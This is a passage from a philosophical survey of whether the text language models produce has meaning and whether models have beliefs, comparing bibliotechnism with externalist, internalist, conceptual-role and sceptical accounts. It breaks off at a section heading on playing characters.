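### Does a model respond to intelligibility or only to statistics?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models are causally sensitive to intelligibility. They imagine a language, English*, that has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose speakers produce text with exactly the same statistical properties as ours. A model trained on their text would have the same parameters as a model trained on English, and would give the same outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to statistical patterns that usually go with intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

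This argument is flawed because it holds the text's statistics fixed, and it is through those statistics that the model responds to whether people can understand the text. By the same reasoning, a smoke alarm isn't sensitive to fire, because it would still go off if someone put out the fire and left the smoke. Text that people can understand normally has different statistics from text that they can't, and models respond to the difference.

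The example also probably doesn't change the property that Lederman and Mahowald had in mind. If the strings in the data stay the same, English speakers could still understand them, so they are still intelligible in English. The example changes only the meaning that the writers gave them. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, the second model's output would mean whatever its words mean in English*, just as a photocopy of a page in English* would. The example does show that what is inside a model can't by itself determine what its output means. Lederman and Mahowald can accept this, because they think the history of the words determines their meaning.

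Another objection from Hattiangadi and Schoubye concerns the word "understand" in the definition of intelligibility. If understanding a sentence only requires finding an interpretation for it, then intelligibility is trivial, because any string means something in some possible language. Understanding might instead require arriving at the same interpretation as whoever produced the sentence. But if models have no intentions, there is no such interpretation to arrive at, and nothing they produce is intelligible.

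The first option is less damaging than it looks. Lederman and Mahowald define intelligibility by the conventions of English, not by those of any possible language. They also don't claim that intelligibility is enough for meaning, since the sentence in the sand is intelligible too. The second option would cause problems even for photocopies if it required agreement with whatever physically produced the marks, because readers of a photocopied page agree with its author, not with the machine. Still, the objection has some force, because a new sentence, unlike a photocopied one, has no author to agree with. Its meaning has to come from its parts and how they combine, and it isn't yet clear that these are enough to determine it.

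### Which meaning does a sentence inherit?

A sentence can be intelligible in more than one way. Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, "A bat is stuck in the window", makes sense whether the bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment. So even if the data makes a model's output intelligible, that only guarantees that the sentence has some meaning. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, the history of the individual words has to determine which meaning it has.

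In a photocopy, or in the output of a unigram model, each "bat" comes from one particular "bat" that somebody wrote. A language model doesn't keep its training data, and every "bat" in the data may have influenced its parameters. If zoologists and baseball writers both contributed to the "bat" in the output, the word might seem to inherit both meanings, or neither. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model encodes "bat" the same way whatever it refers to, so the model's internal state can't determine which meaning the word has either.

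That is true only of the first step of processing. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that older systems represented "bank" by the same list of numbers whether the text was about rivers or finance. A modern model also starts with one list for each word, but then repeatedly changes it based on the surrounding words.

Stone and Stojnić describe how training separates the two senses of "racket". At first, the numbers for different occurrences of the word vary at random. Training then pushes occurrences that appear near "tennis" and "serve" in one direction, because this helps the model predict other sporting words, and pushes those that appear near "din" and "banging" in another. They cite experiments as strong evidence that trained models generally distinguish fine-grained senses of words in this way.

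The counterfactual test could help to settle what a word means, although Lederman and Mahowald don't use it for that purpose. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine asking a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and getting the answer that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The answer would almost certainly have been the same if the developers had removed every text about baseball and cricket from the training data, but almost certainly different if they had removed every text about animals. The "bat" in the answer therefore depends on occurrences that referred to animals, and can inherit its meaning from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that there is no fact about what "bat" means here, and that readers settle on the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant. But it is a fact that the answer came from texts about animals, whatever its readers assume.

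Names that many people share are harder to explain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a model telling a customer named Muhammad his credit score. They are criticising a different theory, on which a name refers to whoever is its main source in the data, so "Muhammad" might refer to a famous boxer instead of the customer. Lederman and Mahowald can avoid this result if the customer's name is in the prompt, for example because he typed it or the bank's software supplied his record. The model can then copy the name from the prompt, which they counted in their preprint as part of the material from which output can inherit its meaning.

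The account explains least about expressions whose reference changes from one occasion to the next. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," the word "she" doesn't inherit its reference from any of the countless women it has referred to in the training data. The most natural reading is that Maya was wearing the glasses, but it could easily have been Sita if she had poor eyesight. The history of the words also doesn't settle whether "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" means that Frank used the briefcase as a weapon. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who give both examples, think that only the speaker's intention can settle such questions. A photocopy inherits the meaning that the writer of the original intended, but when a model produces the sentence for the first time, there is no writer's intention to inherit.

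Stone and Stojnić argue that even in human speech, the rules of the language determine what a pronoun refers to, not the speaker's intentions. The rules do this partly through how one sentence connects to the next. If Stone and Stojnić are right, Lederman and Mahowald could add these rules to their account. Otherwise, bibliotechnists may have to accept that some generated sentences have no definite meaning when the context leaves several readings open. This would be a modest concession, since it wouldn't affect sentences such as "Shakespeare was born in 1564".

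### Is basic meaning only for agents?

Lederman and Mahowald reserve basic meaning for agents by definition. Grindrod objects to this in a footnote because he wants to know whether a model without beliefs, desires or intentions could still use words with non-derivative meaning, and their definition rules that out in advance.

Lederman and Mahowald use "derivative" in two ways. They first define it to cover every meaningful occurrence that an agent did not produce directly. They then propose that derivative meaning depends on a causal chain leading back to basic meaning. The definition is harmless if it only introduces a term, but the proposal is a substantial theory that doesn't follow from it. If Grindrod is right that something without attitudes could use words meaningfully in its own right, its words would count as derivative by the definition even though they didn't derive their meaning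 from anything.

This possibility would cast doubt on bibliotechnism's first claim, though not on its second, that models have no attitudes. Lederman and Mahowald say that if a model's text had meaning that wasn't derivative, there would be an important sense in which the model did more than transmit existing knowledge. The disagreement may be narrower than this suggests, because Grindrod also thinks that linguistic meaning depends on a language that already exists. On his view, a model that used words meaningfully would still depend heavily on the people who had used them before.

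A simpler example shows that derivative meaning need not come from copying. A very precise thermometer may display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the display seems to refer to that temperature, and they explain this by the maker's general intention that the numbers should indicate temperatures. The meaning therefore comes from the maker rather than from an earlier use of the number. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the names in language models' output are connected to human chains of communication, but similarly argues that the output can be meaningful and true because of the designers' intentions.

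Stone and Stojnić think this kind of explanation works for older software but not for chatbots. Engineers who build a program that turns weather data into a written forecast decide which words express which data, but nobody at a chatbot company decides which words the chatbot should use to describe a user's essay. An intention as general as the thermometer maker's might still be enough to make the output English, but the detailed content would have to come from somewhere else, and the training data is the obvious place to look.

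### When models write the training data

In their preprint, Lederman and Mahowald noted that large collections of text probably contain machine-written passages, but they assumed that people had written all the text. The discussion below drops that assumption, so its conclusions are extrapolations from their account and should not be attributed to them.

A photocopy of a photocopy still means what the original page meant. Similarly, if one model learns from human text and a second model learns from the first one's output, the second model's words still trace back to people, only through an extra step. The account allows any number of such steps.

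However, text can lose its meaning over many steps. Hattiangadi and Schoubye remark that someone copying out Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* by hand could make mistakes so bad that the copy no longer had the original's meaning. As a crude illustration, suppose each generation of models turned 1 per cent of the intelligible sentences in its data into nonsense and repaired none. About 90 per cent would still be intelligible after ten generations, and about 37 per cent after a hundred. At some point the first part of the counterfactual test would fail. Developers would presumably notice so much nonsense and filter it out.

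People might not notice if the names in a text changed what they referred to while the sentences stayed intelligible. For example, if there were two minor composers called Johann Keller, an early model might merge their biographies, and later models might learn about them mainly from its output. Eventually there might be hundreds of fluent biographies of a single Keller who wrote the music of both. On Devitt's theory, when people make this sort of mistake, later encounters with the bearer can tie the name to him again. Models that learn only from each other have no such encounters, so the name might end up without a definite reference. The test for intelligibility would not detect this, because every sentence would pass.

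In practice, people often edit or approve generated text before another model learns from it. A journalist may ask a chatbot for a paragraph, correct a date and publish the result under her own name. She believes the paragraph and intends her readers to believe it. It is unclear whether she has produced the sentences "directly", as basic meaning requires, and Lederman and Mahowald admit that their distinction is rough. But she resembles an employer who signs a letter that a secretary drafted. If signing is enough to give the letter basic meaning, then anyone who adopts generated text as their own gives the chain a new human starting point.

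Training with rewards raises a different problem. When a model learns from its own attempts at mathematics, its words still come from its earlier training and can inherit their meanings from it. But if a program checks only the final answer, the training rewards any steps that lead to a correct one, including steps that no one could understand. If the steps stay intelligible after long training of this kind, this may be partly because intelligible steps happen to reach the right answer more often. The intelligibility of human text would then explain only part of the intelligibility of the model's text, and the comparison with a photocopier would be less apt.

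The most extreme case is a chain of copying that no person started. Hattiangadi and Schoubye observe that if an ant happened to leave a trail in the shape of a sentence, a photograph of the trail would have no more meaning than the trail did. Suppose a random process had happened to produce exactly the text used to train some model. A model trained on the random text could have the same parameters as the real one and give the same answers to every question, but on Lederman and Mahowald's account its answers would mean nothing, and neither would the output of any model trained on them. People who think that meaning depends on what a system can do with words will find this hard to accept, but two identical photocopies would also differ in meaning if one came from a page of Carson's book and the other from a photograph of marks in the sand.

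## Other accounts of what generated text means

Lederman and Mahowald think that a model's sentences inherit their meaning from the people who wrote its training data. Some of their critics think that generated text can be meaningful without inheriting anything in this way, and others think that no inheritance could make it meaningful. Stone and Stojnić present the choice as a conflict between three claims, which can't all be true:

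1. The output of chatbots is meaningful.
2. Output is meaningful only if whatever produced it had an intention to communicate.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

Bibliotechnists accept that chatbots have no intentions, so they have to reject one of the other claims. Lederman and Mahowald reject the second because of cases like the photocopier. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), deny that chatbots lack intentions. According to Stone and Stojnić, Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with beliefs and desires like a person's. If they are right, bibliotechnism is false whatever generated text means. Most other rival accounts don't attribute intentions to models, and they differ on whether a model's words can have meaning without intentions.

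### Words that belong to a speech community

Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) starts from externalism about meaning, the theory that what a word means depends partly on its history and its community, not only on the speaker's mind. Its main example is Luke, who reads a sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano and texts it to a friend: "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. Luke's only belief about Peano is true of Gödel, but his text is still a false statement about Peano rather than a true one about Gödel.

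Words for kinds of things can work the same way. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, someone who can't tell elms from beeches points to an elm and says "This is a beech." We count this as false, so the speaker's word "beech" must refer to beeches, even though nothing in the speaker's mind distinguishes the two trees. This is partly because ordinary speakers defer to experts.

These examples undermine the argument that a language model's word "apple" can't refer to apples because the model has received only strings of symbols and has never seen or tasted an apple. Luke can refer to Peano without having met him. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the strings in the training data have histories, which can connect them with apples and with Peano even if the model has no access to those histories.

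Mandelkern and Linzen's argument applies only if the model belongs to a speech community whose uses of the word trace back to the thing it refers to. They don't claim to show that models meet this condition, but they note in support that chatbots converse in fairly ordinary ways, and that a model should be able to learn inferences such as the one from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". The main doubt is whether a model can have the intentions that reference may require. Luke's case shows that a speaker need not intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, but he may still need to intend to use the name as his community does, even if he never puts that intention into words. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention, as a small child can and an ant can't.

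If belonging to a speech community requires even such a slight intention, then a model whose words refer in this way has at least one attitude, and bibliotechnism is false. If it requires none, bibliotechnists can explain simply why "Shakespeare" in a model's output refers to Shakespeare, without the comparison with photocopiers. Lederman and Mahowald deny that models belong to our speech communities but think that the models' words refer anyway.

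Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to use it to exchange messages. Most people would say that he had joined our speech community and could refer to Peano, which is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But one of Izzy's messages is "Get me out of here!", and he presumably wants to get out, so the example is little evidence about whether a system without desires can refer.

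Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from two other theories of language. Gareth Evans's theory holds that the meaning of a name consists partly in a naming practice that circulates in a community. The meaning of a word, in Ruth Millikan's theory, depends on its history of reproduction. Neither theory clearly requires each new use of a word to come with an intention to communicate. Grindrod grants that words may get their meaning from such intentions, but thinks the words of language models may get theirs in another way.

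### Does using a name require an intention?

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch (2025) tries to answer the question about intentions that Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. He assumes that present models have no mental states, at least not in the sense that we do, and argues that many of their words refer to the same things as ours. He does not ask whether the model itself refers to anything by using those words.

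The obstacle is Kripke's condition that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. Koch takes this to require only that the speaker not intend to use the name differently, and rejects the reading on which the speaker must explicitly intend to use it in the same way. The person who named a hedgehog after Napoleon fails the weaker condition, but a model with no intentions meets it automatically. Koch concludes that training can pass on the reference of names from the data to the output, and extends this conclusion to many words for kinds of things.

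Koch's account suits bibliotechnism well because it assumes that models have no attitudes and explains how their words can still refer. It would replace part of Lederman and Mahowald's explanation without contradicting either claim of the view they were defending.

The philosopher Mitchell Green objects to Koch's treatment of Kripke's condition. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (Green 2025) proposes a third reading, in which the speaker must intend to use the name in the same way, but the intention can be implicit, like most of the intentions people have when they walk or eat. Suppose a woman uses the name "Barack Obama" several times, then tells us that she didn't intend to refer to anyone. We would begin to doubt that she had been referring to the former president, even though she hadn't intended to use his name in an unusual way.

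This example makes it doubtful that the woman referred to Obama, but it doesn't refute Koch, whose claim is about the name she used. Green insists on the difference between what speakers mean and what their words mean. He agrees with Koch that the names in a model's output refer, but thinks there is an easier way to show it.

Green's alternative relies on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is roughly the act of uttering words as words of a particular language, in keeping with its grammar. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it is a Swahili sentence with a noun and a verb. He would have uttered a sentence that means the dog barks, without knowing that it means this. Dust that settled in the shape of the same sentence would contain no words, because grammar had no influence on how it settled. Language models have learned a great deal of grammar, so Green concludes that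 they produce real words with their usual meanings. His argument also covers words such as "all", "not" and "might", which a causal theory of names doesn't explain.

Lederman and Mahowald would find this condition too weak for whole sentences, but present models respond to much more than grammar, so the difference hardly matters for their ordinary output. Bibliotechnists can accept Green's account too. He calls what the model does an act, but takes no position on whether a machine can understand language or assert anything. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch (2025) has since defended the causal approach and objected to the one based on Austin.

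### What a word's history explains

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, denies that a word's history is generally enough to make it refer. One of Mandelkern and Linzen's examples is Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Our word "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ because people on Earth had H₂O around them when they used the word. Ostertag bases his objection on work about contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing is the case and not another.

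Such explanations can be incomplete. A dislike of coffee may explain why someone ordered tea and not coffee, but not why she ordered a drink at all. Similarly, the history of "water" could explain why it refers to H₂O and not to XYZ without explaining why it refers to anything. Reference might first require something else, such as an intention.

If Ostertag is right, Mandelkern and Linzen's quick argument fails, but generated names may still refer to something. The objection has less force against Lederman and Mahowald's account. On that account, a generated name refers because it comes from a name that already referred, which seems to be enough for names in photocopies.

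In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy accept Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion, with qualifications, for a narrow class of words. Mandelkern and Linzen's examples are proper names and words for natural kinds, such as "Peano" and "water". Baggio and Murphy argue that the history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to concepts, not to an object that someone once named. They add that "here" depends on where the speaker is, and it is unclear where a language model is. They say the same criticism applies to Lederman and Mahowald.

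Baggio and Murphy overstate how far their objection applies to Lederman and Mahowald, who count only proper names as referring and trace a generated word back to the people who wrote it, not to an object. The word "democracy" can therefore inherit whatever meaning it had for those people. "Here" and "she" do pose a difficulty for this account, both for the same reason.

Baggio and Murphy also reject the externalist idea of reference. As internalists, they think that words are instructions to the minds that process them, and that people can communicate because their individual languages overlap. They follow the philosopher P. F. Strawson in holding that people, not words, refer. On this view, Luke's text and an ant trail of the same shape give a reader exactly the same data, but the reader supposes that only Luke had something in mind.

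Baggio and Murphy want people to be able to check generated text for errors. If a model writes "Peano taught in Bologna", readers should be able to call this false. Baggio and Murphy suggest that a text can be about something without referring to it. On their view, a model's summary of physics papers is about electrons because the same claims would be about electrons if a person had made them.

If the internalists are right, Lederman and Mahowald are wrong to say that names in generated text refer. But names in a printed book wouldn't refer either, so the comparison between models and books would still hold. The internalists also agree with bibliotechnists that models can't form intentions to communicate.

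### The argument that the output has no meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models produce no meaningful text at all:

1. What something produces has a literal meaning only if it has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have those attitudes.
3. Therefore, the output of language models has no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman called Sita who sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

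Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only a speaker's attitudes can connect her words with one set of conventions. They argue that any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something must determine which language she is using. In Canadian English, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, but in British English it may be about a car. This is their answer to the possible objection that intentions only select among meanings a word already has.

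The attitudes that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of speakers are modest. A child can speak without having the concept of a convention, and few adults could state the conventions they follow. On their account, Sita has an implicit intention to communicate a thought if that thought explains what she says.

The second premise is that models lack even these implicit attitudes. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University, she remembers where the trains go and, because she wants to help, tells them to take the F train from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street. A model only calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that it has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult. If it has implicit beliefs at all, they are about which pieces of text tend to occur together. They also point out that the next piece is chosen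 randomly, so a model may give inconsistent answers to the same question, whereas the different wordings Sita might choose all express the same belief.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe the calculation correctly, but we can't infer from it what the model has learned in order to do it well. By their own definition, an implicit belief about the subway would be an internal structure whose parts correspond to parts of the subway and vary with their properties. A model might develop such a structure because it helps to predict text about trains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports Ellie Pavlick's 2023 argument that researchers should study models' internal representations and not rely on thought experiments alone. If she is right, the second premise needs evidence about those representations, not just a description of the training task.

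Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to the externalists that reference still requires intentions. They accept that people can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, but note that Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, still required an intention to keep a name's reference. In their version of Luke's story, a woman called Lucy acquires a concept of Peano from an unreliable website, and this concept explains her later uses of the name. If she called her pet aardvark "Peano", explaining her uses of the pet's name would require a second concept. They argue that models can't have intentions of this sort, so models can't defer to a community as Lucy does. The reply works only if Koch's weaker reading of Kripke's condition is wrong, since a model could satisfy that reading without any concept of Peano.

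The theory that a name refers to its main source in the data comes from Cappelen and Dever's earlier book *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that causes are everywhere and most effects don't represent their causes. This is a fair objection to a theory that tries to explain reference by causation alone. Lederman and Mahowald don't attempt this, because their causal chain starts with words that people had already used meaningfully.

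If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, Lederman and Mahowald have failed to explain how generated text can be meaningful, but bibliotechnism could still be true. Its denial that models have attitudes is close to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise. Their view would also remove the problem of invented names, because a text with no meaning contains no names that refer.

### Can text alone teach what words mean?

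Hattiangadi and Schoubye build on an argument that the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, as Koch retells it, a superintelligent octopus learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It may come to imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly, but it has never been on land and can't connect the word with coconuts. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" means, and that a model can't learn meanings from text alone either. But in a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the researchers working on language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

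The octopus argument concerns what a model can learn. Mandelkern and Linzen note that they ask a different question, which is only whether a model's words refer. The octopus could fail to know what a coconut is and still send a message about coconuts, just as Luke can send one about Peano. Bender and Koller could therefore be right even if Lederman and Mahowald are too. Bender and Koller's conclusion would help bibliotechnists, because something that can't grasp what "coconut" means is unlikely to have beliefs about coconuts.

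Other sceptics make the stronger claim that the text itself lacks meaning. In the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots", Bender and three co-authors wrote that the meaning readers find in such text is an illusion, because the text has no communicative intent behind it. Green points out that this doesn't follow. Without that intent, nobody meant anything by the text, but its words may still have their linguistic meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen also list Lisa Miracchi Titus, who wrote in 2024 about whether ChatGPT has semantic understanding, among those who doubt that models' words are connected to things in the way that meaning requires.

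Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus argument wrongly assumes that reference determines meaning. They favour a theory on which a concept's meaning comes largely from its role in relation to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains the theory by observing that nobody learns what a prime number is by looking at one. The same is true of justice and quarks. Text contains a great deal of information about how such concepts are related, and Piantadosi and Hill conclude that models probably capture important aspects of meaning. They add that nobody can settle the matter by looking at a model's design, data or training objective, because the answer depends on how the model's internal states are related.

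This theory is harder for bibliotechnists to accept than the externalist ones. If words get their meaning from relations inside the model, they don't inherit it from human writers, although the model may have learned those relations from human writing. Even the answers of the model trained on random text would then mean as much as a real model's. Many philosophers who hold the theory also describe a concept's role as its role in someone's reasoning, and a model that reasons with concepts would come close to having beliefs.

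Hattiangadi and Schoubye test conceptual-role theory on the word "and", where it looks most plausible. Suppose that a model reliably moves from "A" and "B" to "A and B", and from "A and B" to either part. Some conceptual-role theorists would say that the model's "and" therefore means what ours does. But an electronic AND gate follows the same pattern: its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. The pattern has the meaning of "and" only if A and B stand for propositions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think they have already shown that a model's outputs don't express propositions.

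A conceptual-role theorist would reject that last step. They can also say that meaning depends on the whole network of relations, and that an AND gate has nothing corresponding to "Shakespeare", "born" or "earlier". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that even a very large network might fit more than one subject matter, and that nothing inside it would determine which. This would be a good reason to combine the theory with an externalist one, so that relations inside the model determine part of a word's meaning and the word's history determines what it refers to.

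### Learning from text that means nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use what they call ersatz meaning to explain how so many people can learn from generated text if it is meaningless. Readers in effect pretend that a competent speaker produced the text, and use the question and their general knowledge to work out what such a speaker would have meant. When several interpretations are possible, they do best to choose the one most likely to give them true beliefs. Someone who reads a model's directions to New York University this way can take the F train and get there, but on this view she hasn't learned the route from testimony, because nobody has told her anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how she does come to know it.

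Mallory's fictionalism is similar. As Koch summarises it, models don't produce meaningful text, and people who treat the text as meaningful are taking part in a useful fiction.

Pretence can explain how a reader gets from marks on a screen to a proposition about trains, but not why the proposition is so often true. An ant's trail would be a poor guide to the subway even if someone read it as directions. The obvious explanation for the accuracy of the model's directions is that they depend on what people who knew the trains had written, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this.

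Hattiangadi and Schoubye can agree with Lederman and Mahowald that generated text depends on human writing and that people learn from it. The two sides disagree about text that nobody reads. Suppose a model writes directions to the university and the user closes the window without looking. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, the directions were already true or false, like a photocopied page in a locked drawer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about the photocopy, but they have to say that the unread directions never meant anything.

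Bibliotechnists could accept either answer, because a tool that leads people to form true beliefs by pretending still lets them use information that other people produced. But it would be a stranger cultural technology than a library, because a library's books have meaning before anyone opens them.

### Sentences whose producers meant something else

Stone and Stojnić defend the ordinary view that chatbots produce meaningful sentences. They deny that meaning requires matching intentions, even in people. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She didn't intend to use the word "rats", but her answer is false, not meaningless, and she loses the point. Or suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, it would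 be odd to say that the message had no meaning.

Stone and Stojnić's explanation draws on psychological models of speech. In these models, a speaker first has a message in mind, which activates a network of stored words. The concept of a dog activates "dog", but also related words such as "cat" and "bone". The speech process selects the most active word, and further processes determine its form and pronunciation. Because these processes are automatic, they sometimes go wrong, as when a speaker says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket". Stone and Stojnić conclude that the word a person has used is the one this process selected, whatever the person intended. It is the same word that other people use because its causal history goes back to the word's first introduction. The conventions of the language give it its usual meaning.

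This also explains the case of Sita and the bat differently. Her statement was false because she had selected the word for the animal, so there is no need to suppose that her intention gave the word its meaning. Speakers usually select the word they intend, so it is easy to think that the intention determines the meaning when the selection does.

Stone and Stojnić argue that language models also learn words from people's uses and select among them, so the words they produce are English words with their ordinary meanings. The model doesn't have to follow the conventions of English intentionally, just as a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to obey the rules.

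Slips of the tongue don't quite establish this, because they show only that a speaker can use a word without intending to use that word. The contestant in the quiz didn't intend to say "rats", but she did intend to answer in English, and the doctor intended to write a message in English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this and still insist that a producer needs some intention to use the language. The chess program is a better comparison, because it has no intention to play chess. But its designers intended it to play chess, and a sceptic could say that its moves count as chess because of them.

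Stone and Stojnić separate questions about language from questions about systems. They imagine three chatbots that produce the same conversation. People secretly write the first one's replies, the second stitches together passages from a collection of texts, and the third is a language model. They say the sentences have the same meaning in all three cases, but they don't try to answer the harder question of what, if anything, the system itself means by them.

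If this account is right, it covers both people and models, so bibliotechnists don't need the distinction between basic and derivative meaning to explain ordinary generated sentences. But then neither side could use the meaningfulness of those sentences as evidence about whether models have attitudes, because a model could produce any number of new and true sentences with or without having beliefs.

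### "Madrid is the capital of Spain"

Stone and Stojnić use an example from Cappelen and Dever in which a user asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain, and it answers "Madrid is the capital of Spain." The answer contains no pronoun and no word like "here", so it avoids the cases that cause the most trouble for theories based on history.

| Account | Verdict on the sentence | Reason |
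|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald | It has its ordinary meaning, which is derivative. | Its words come from human text, and it is intelligible because that text was. |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | "Madrid" refers to Madrid if Claude belongs to our speech community. | The community's uses of the name go back to the city. |
| Koch | "Madrid" refers to Madrid. | Training passes on the name's reference, and Claude has no intention to use it differently. |
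| Green | It has its ordinary meaning. | Claude produced it in a way that is sensitive to English grammar. |
| Ostertag | The history of "Madrid" doesn't show that the name refers here. | A word's history doesn't generally ground its reference. |
| Baggio and Murphy | It is about Madrid, but "Madrid" doesn't refer to the city. | People refer, and models lack the mental structures for it. |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | It has no literal meaning. | Claude had no suitable intentions. |
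| Mallory | It has no meaning, but it is useful to treat it as if it did. | Treating generated text as meaningful is a fiction. |
| Titus | "Madrid" is not connected with the city as meaning requires. | Models' words never achieve reference. |
| Bender and Koller | Claude doesn't know what it means, if it learned only from text. | Text alone can't teach a model to connect "Madrid" with the city. |
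| Piantadosi and Hill | It probably has important aspects of its ordinary meaning. | This depends on how Claude's internal states for "Madrid", "capital" and "Spain" are related. |
| Stone and Stojnić | It has its ordinary meaning and is true. | Claude selected English words with the right history, and the conventions of English do the rest. |
| Cappelen and Dever | It has its ordinary meaning, and Claude means it. | Claude is an agent with beliefs and intentions. |

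If Claude had answered "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", anyone who thinks the sentence has its ordinary meaning could call the answer false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that it was neither true nor false, and that a user who believed the answer was misled by their own interpretation of it.

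## Arguments that language models have no beliefs

Even if Lederman and Mahowald are right about how generated text gets its meaning, bibliotechnists need separate arguments that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The most familiar argument starts from what a model computes.

### Predicting words

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, imagines that Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she also asks a simple chatbot, which gives the same answer. Alice might say that Bob and the chatbot both knew. Shanahan thinks this is harmless as a casual remark, like saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, but that the chatbot doesn't literally know anything about Burundi. His argument is roughly this:

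1. A language model only calculates which words are likely to come next.
2. Knowing which words are likely to come next is different from believing what they say.
3. A system has beliefs about the world only if it can check what it says against the world and revise it.
4. Putting a model into a simple chatbot doesn't give it this ability.
5. Therefore, neither the model nor the chatbot literally has beliefs about the world.

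Shanahan argues that predicting words differs from believing what they say. The word "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", for example, but nobody could believe that twinkle twinkle little. A model also completes a sentence about Neil Armstrong walking on the Moon in the same way as one about Frodo Baggins returning to the Shire, though only the first is about the real world.

These examples show that a system could predict words without believing anything, but not that every such system lacks beliefs, because storing facts about Africa may be the best way to predict sentences about Africa. Shanahan considers this reply and allows that a model may contain a great deal of knowledge, but only in the way an encyclopedia does. He argues that, whatever mechanisms the model has developed, it has no access to anything outside the text that would show whether a sentence is true.

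The argument therefore depends mainly on the requirement that believers can revise their beliefs. This requirement is hard to state in a way that excludes chatbots but includes everyone who has beliefs. A man with severe amnesia may form no lasting new memories, but he still believes that Paris is in France. He can take in what someone tells him during a conversation, but so can a chatbot when a user corrects it.

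Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, emphasises that people can go and look at things. He says the word "belief" fits best when, for example, someone wonders whether a pot is full of water, walks over and looks into it. His earlier paper said that models don't literally have beliefs. He explains that he meant the word isn't always appropriate for a model, even where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing, and he rejects the reading that models are nothing but word predictors and so cannot have beliefs. He thinks the word becomes more appropriate as developers add vision, the ability to run programs and control of a robot. His position is much weaker than bibliotechnism, and it supports bibliotechnism less as chatbots gain more ways of finding things out.

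Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue against the claim that predicting words is all a model does. They compare language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy once its makers sold it as one and changed it to suit children, for instance by adding colours. Similarly, developers first train models to predict words and then train them further to answer questions and give advice. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but they think it is still only a water displacer, because its makers designed it for that and don't seem to have changed the basic product since. They add that word prediction alone doesn't explain why a system trained on baseball can list the no-hitters of the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg.

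Something can gain a new function, as Play-Doh did when it became a toy. This is a good reply to anyone who says that a model is "just" predicting words, but it doesn't show that the model has beliefs. A talking clock has the function of telling people the time, yet it has no beliefs about the time.

*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses Stoljar and Zhang's argument that language models don't think. They hold that if models think, they are rational, meaning that most of their inferences are correct. But a model's premises would always be about patterns of words, and Stoljar and Zhang think that such premises don't support conclusions about the world. They concede that a model's conclusions might be about words too, in which case its inferences could be correct. Someone could make this concession and still deny that models think about things in the world, such as Rwanda, but a bibliotechnist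 can't, because bibliotechnism denies that models have any beliefs, including beliefs about words.

### Playing characters

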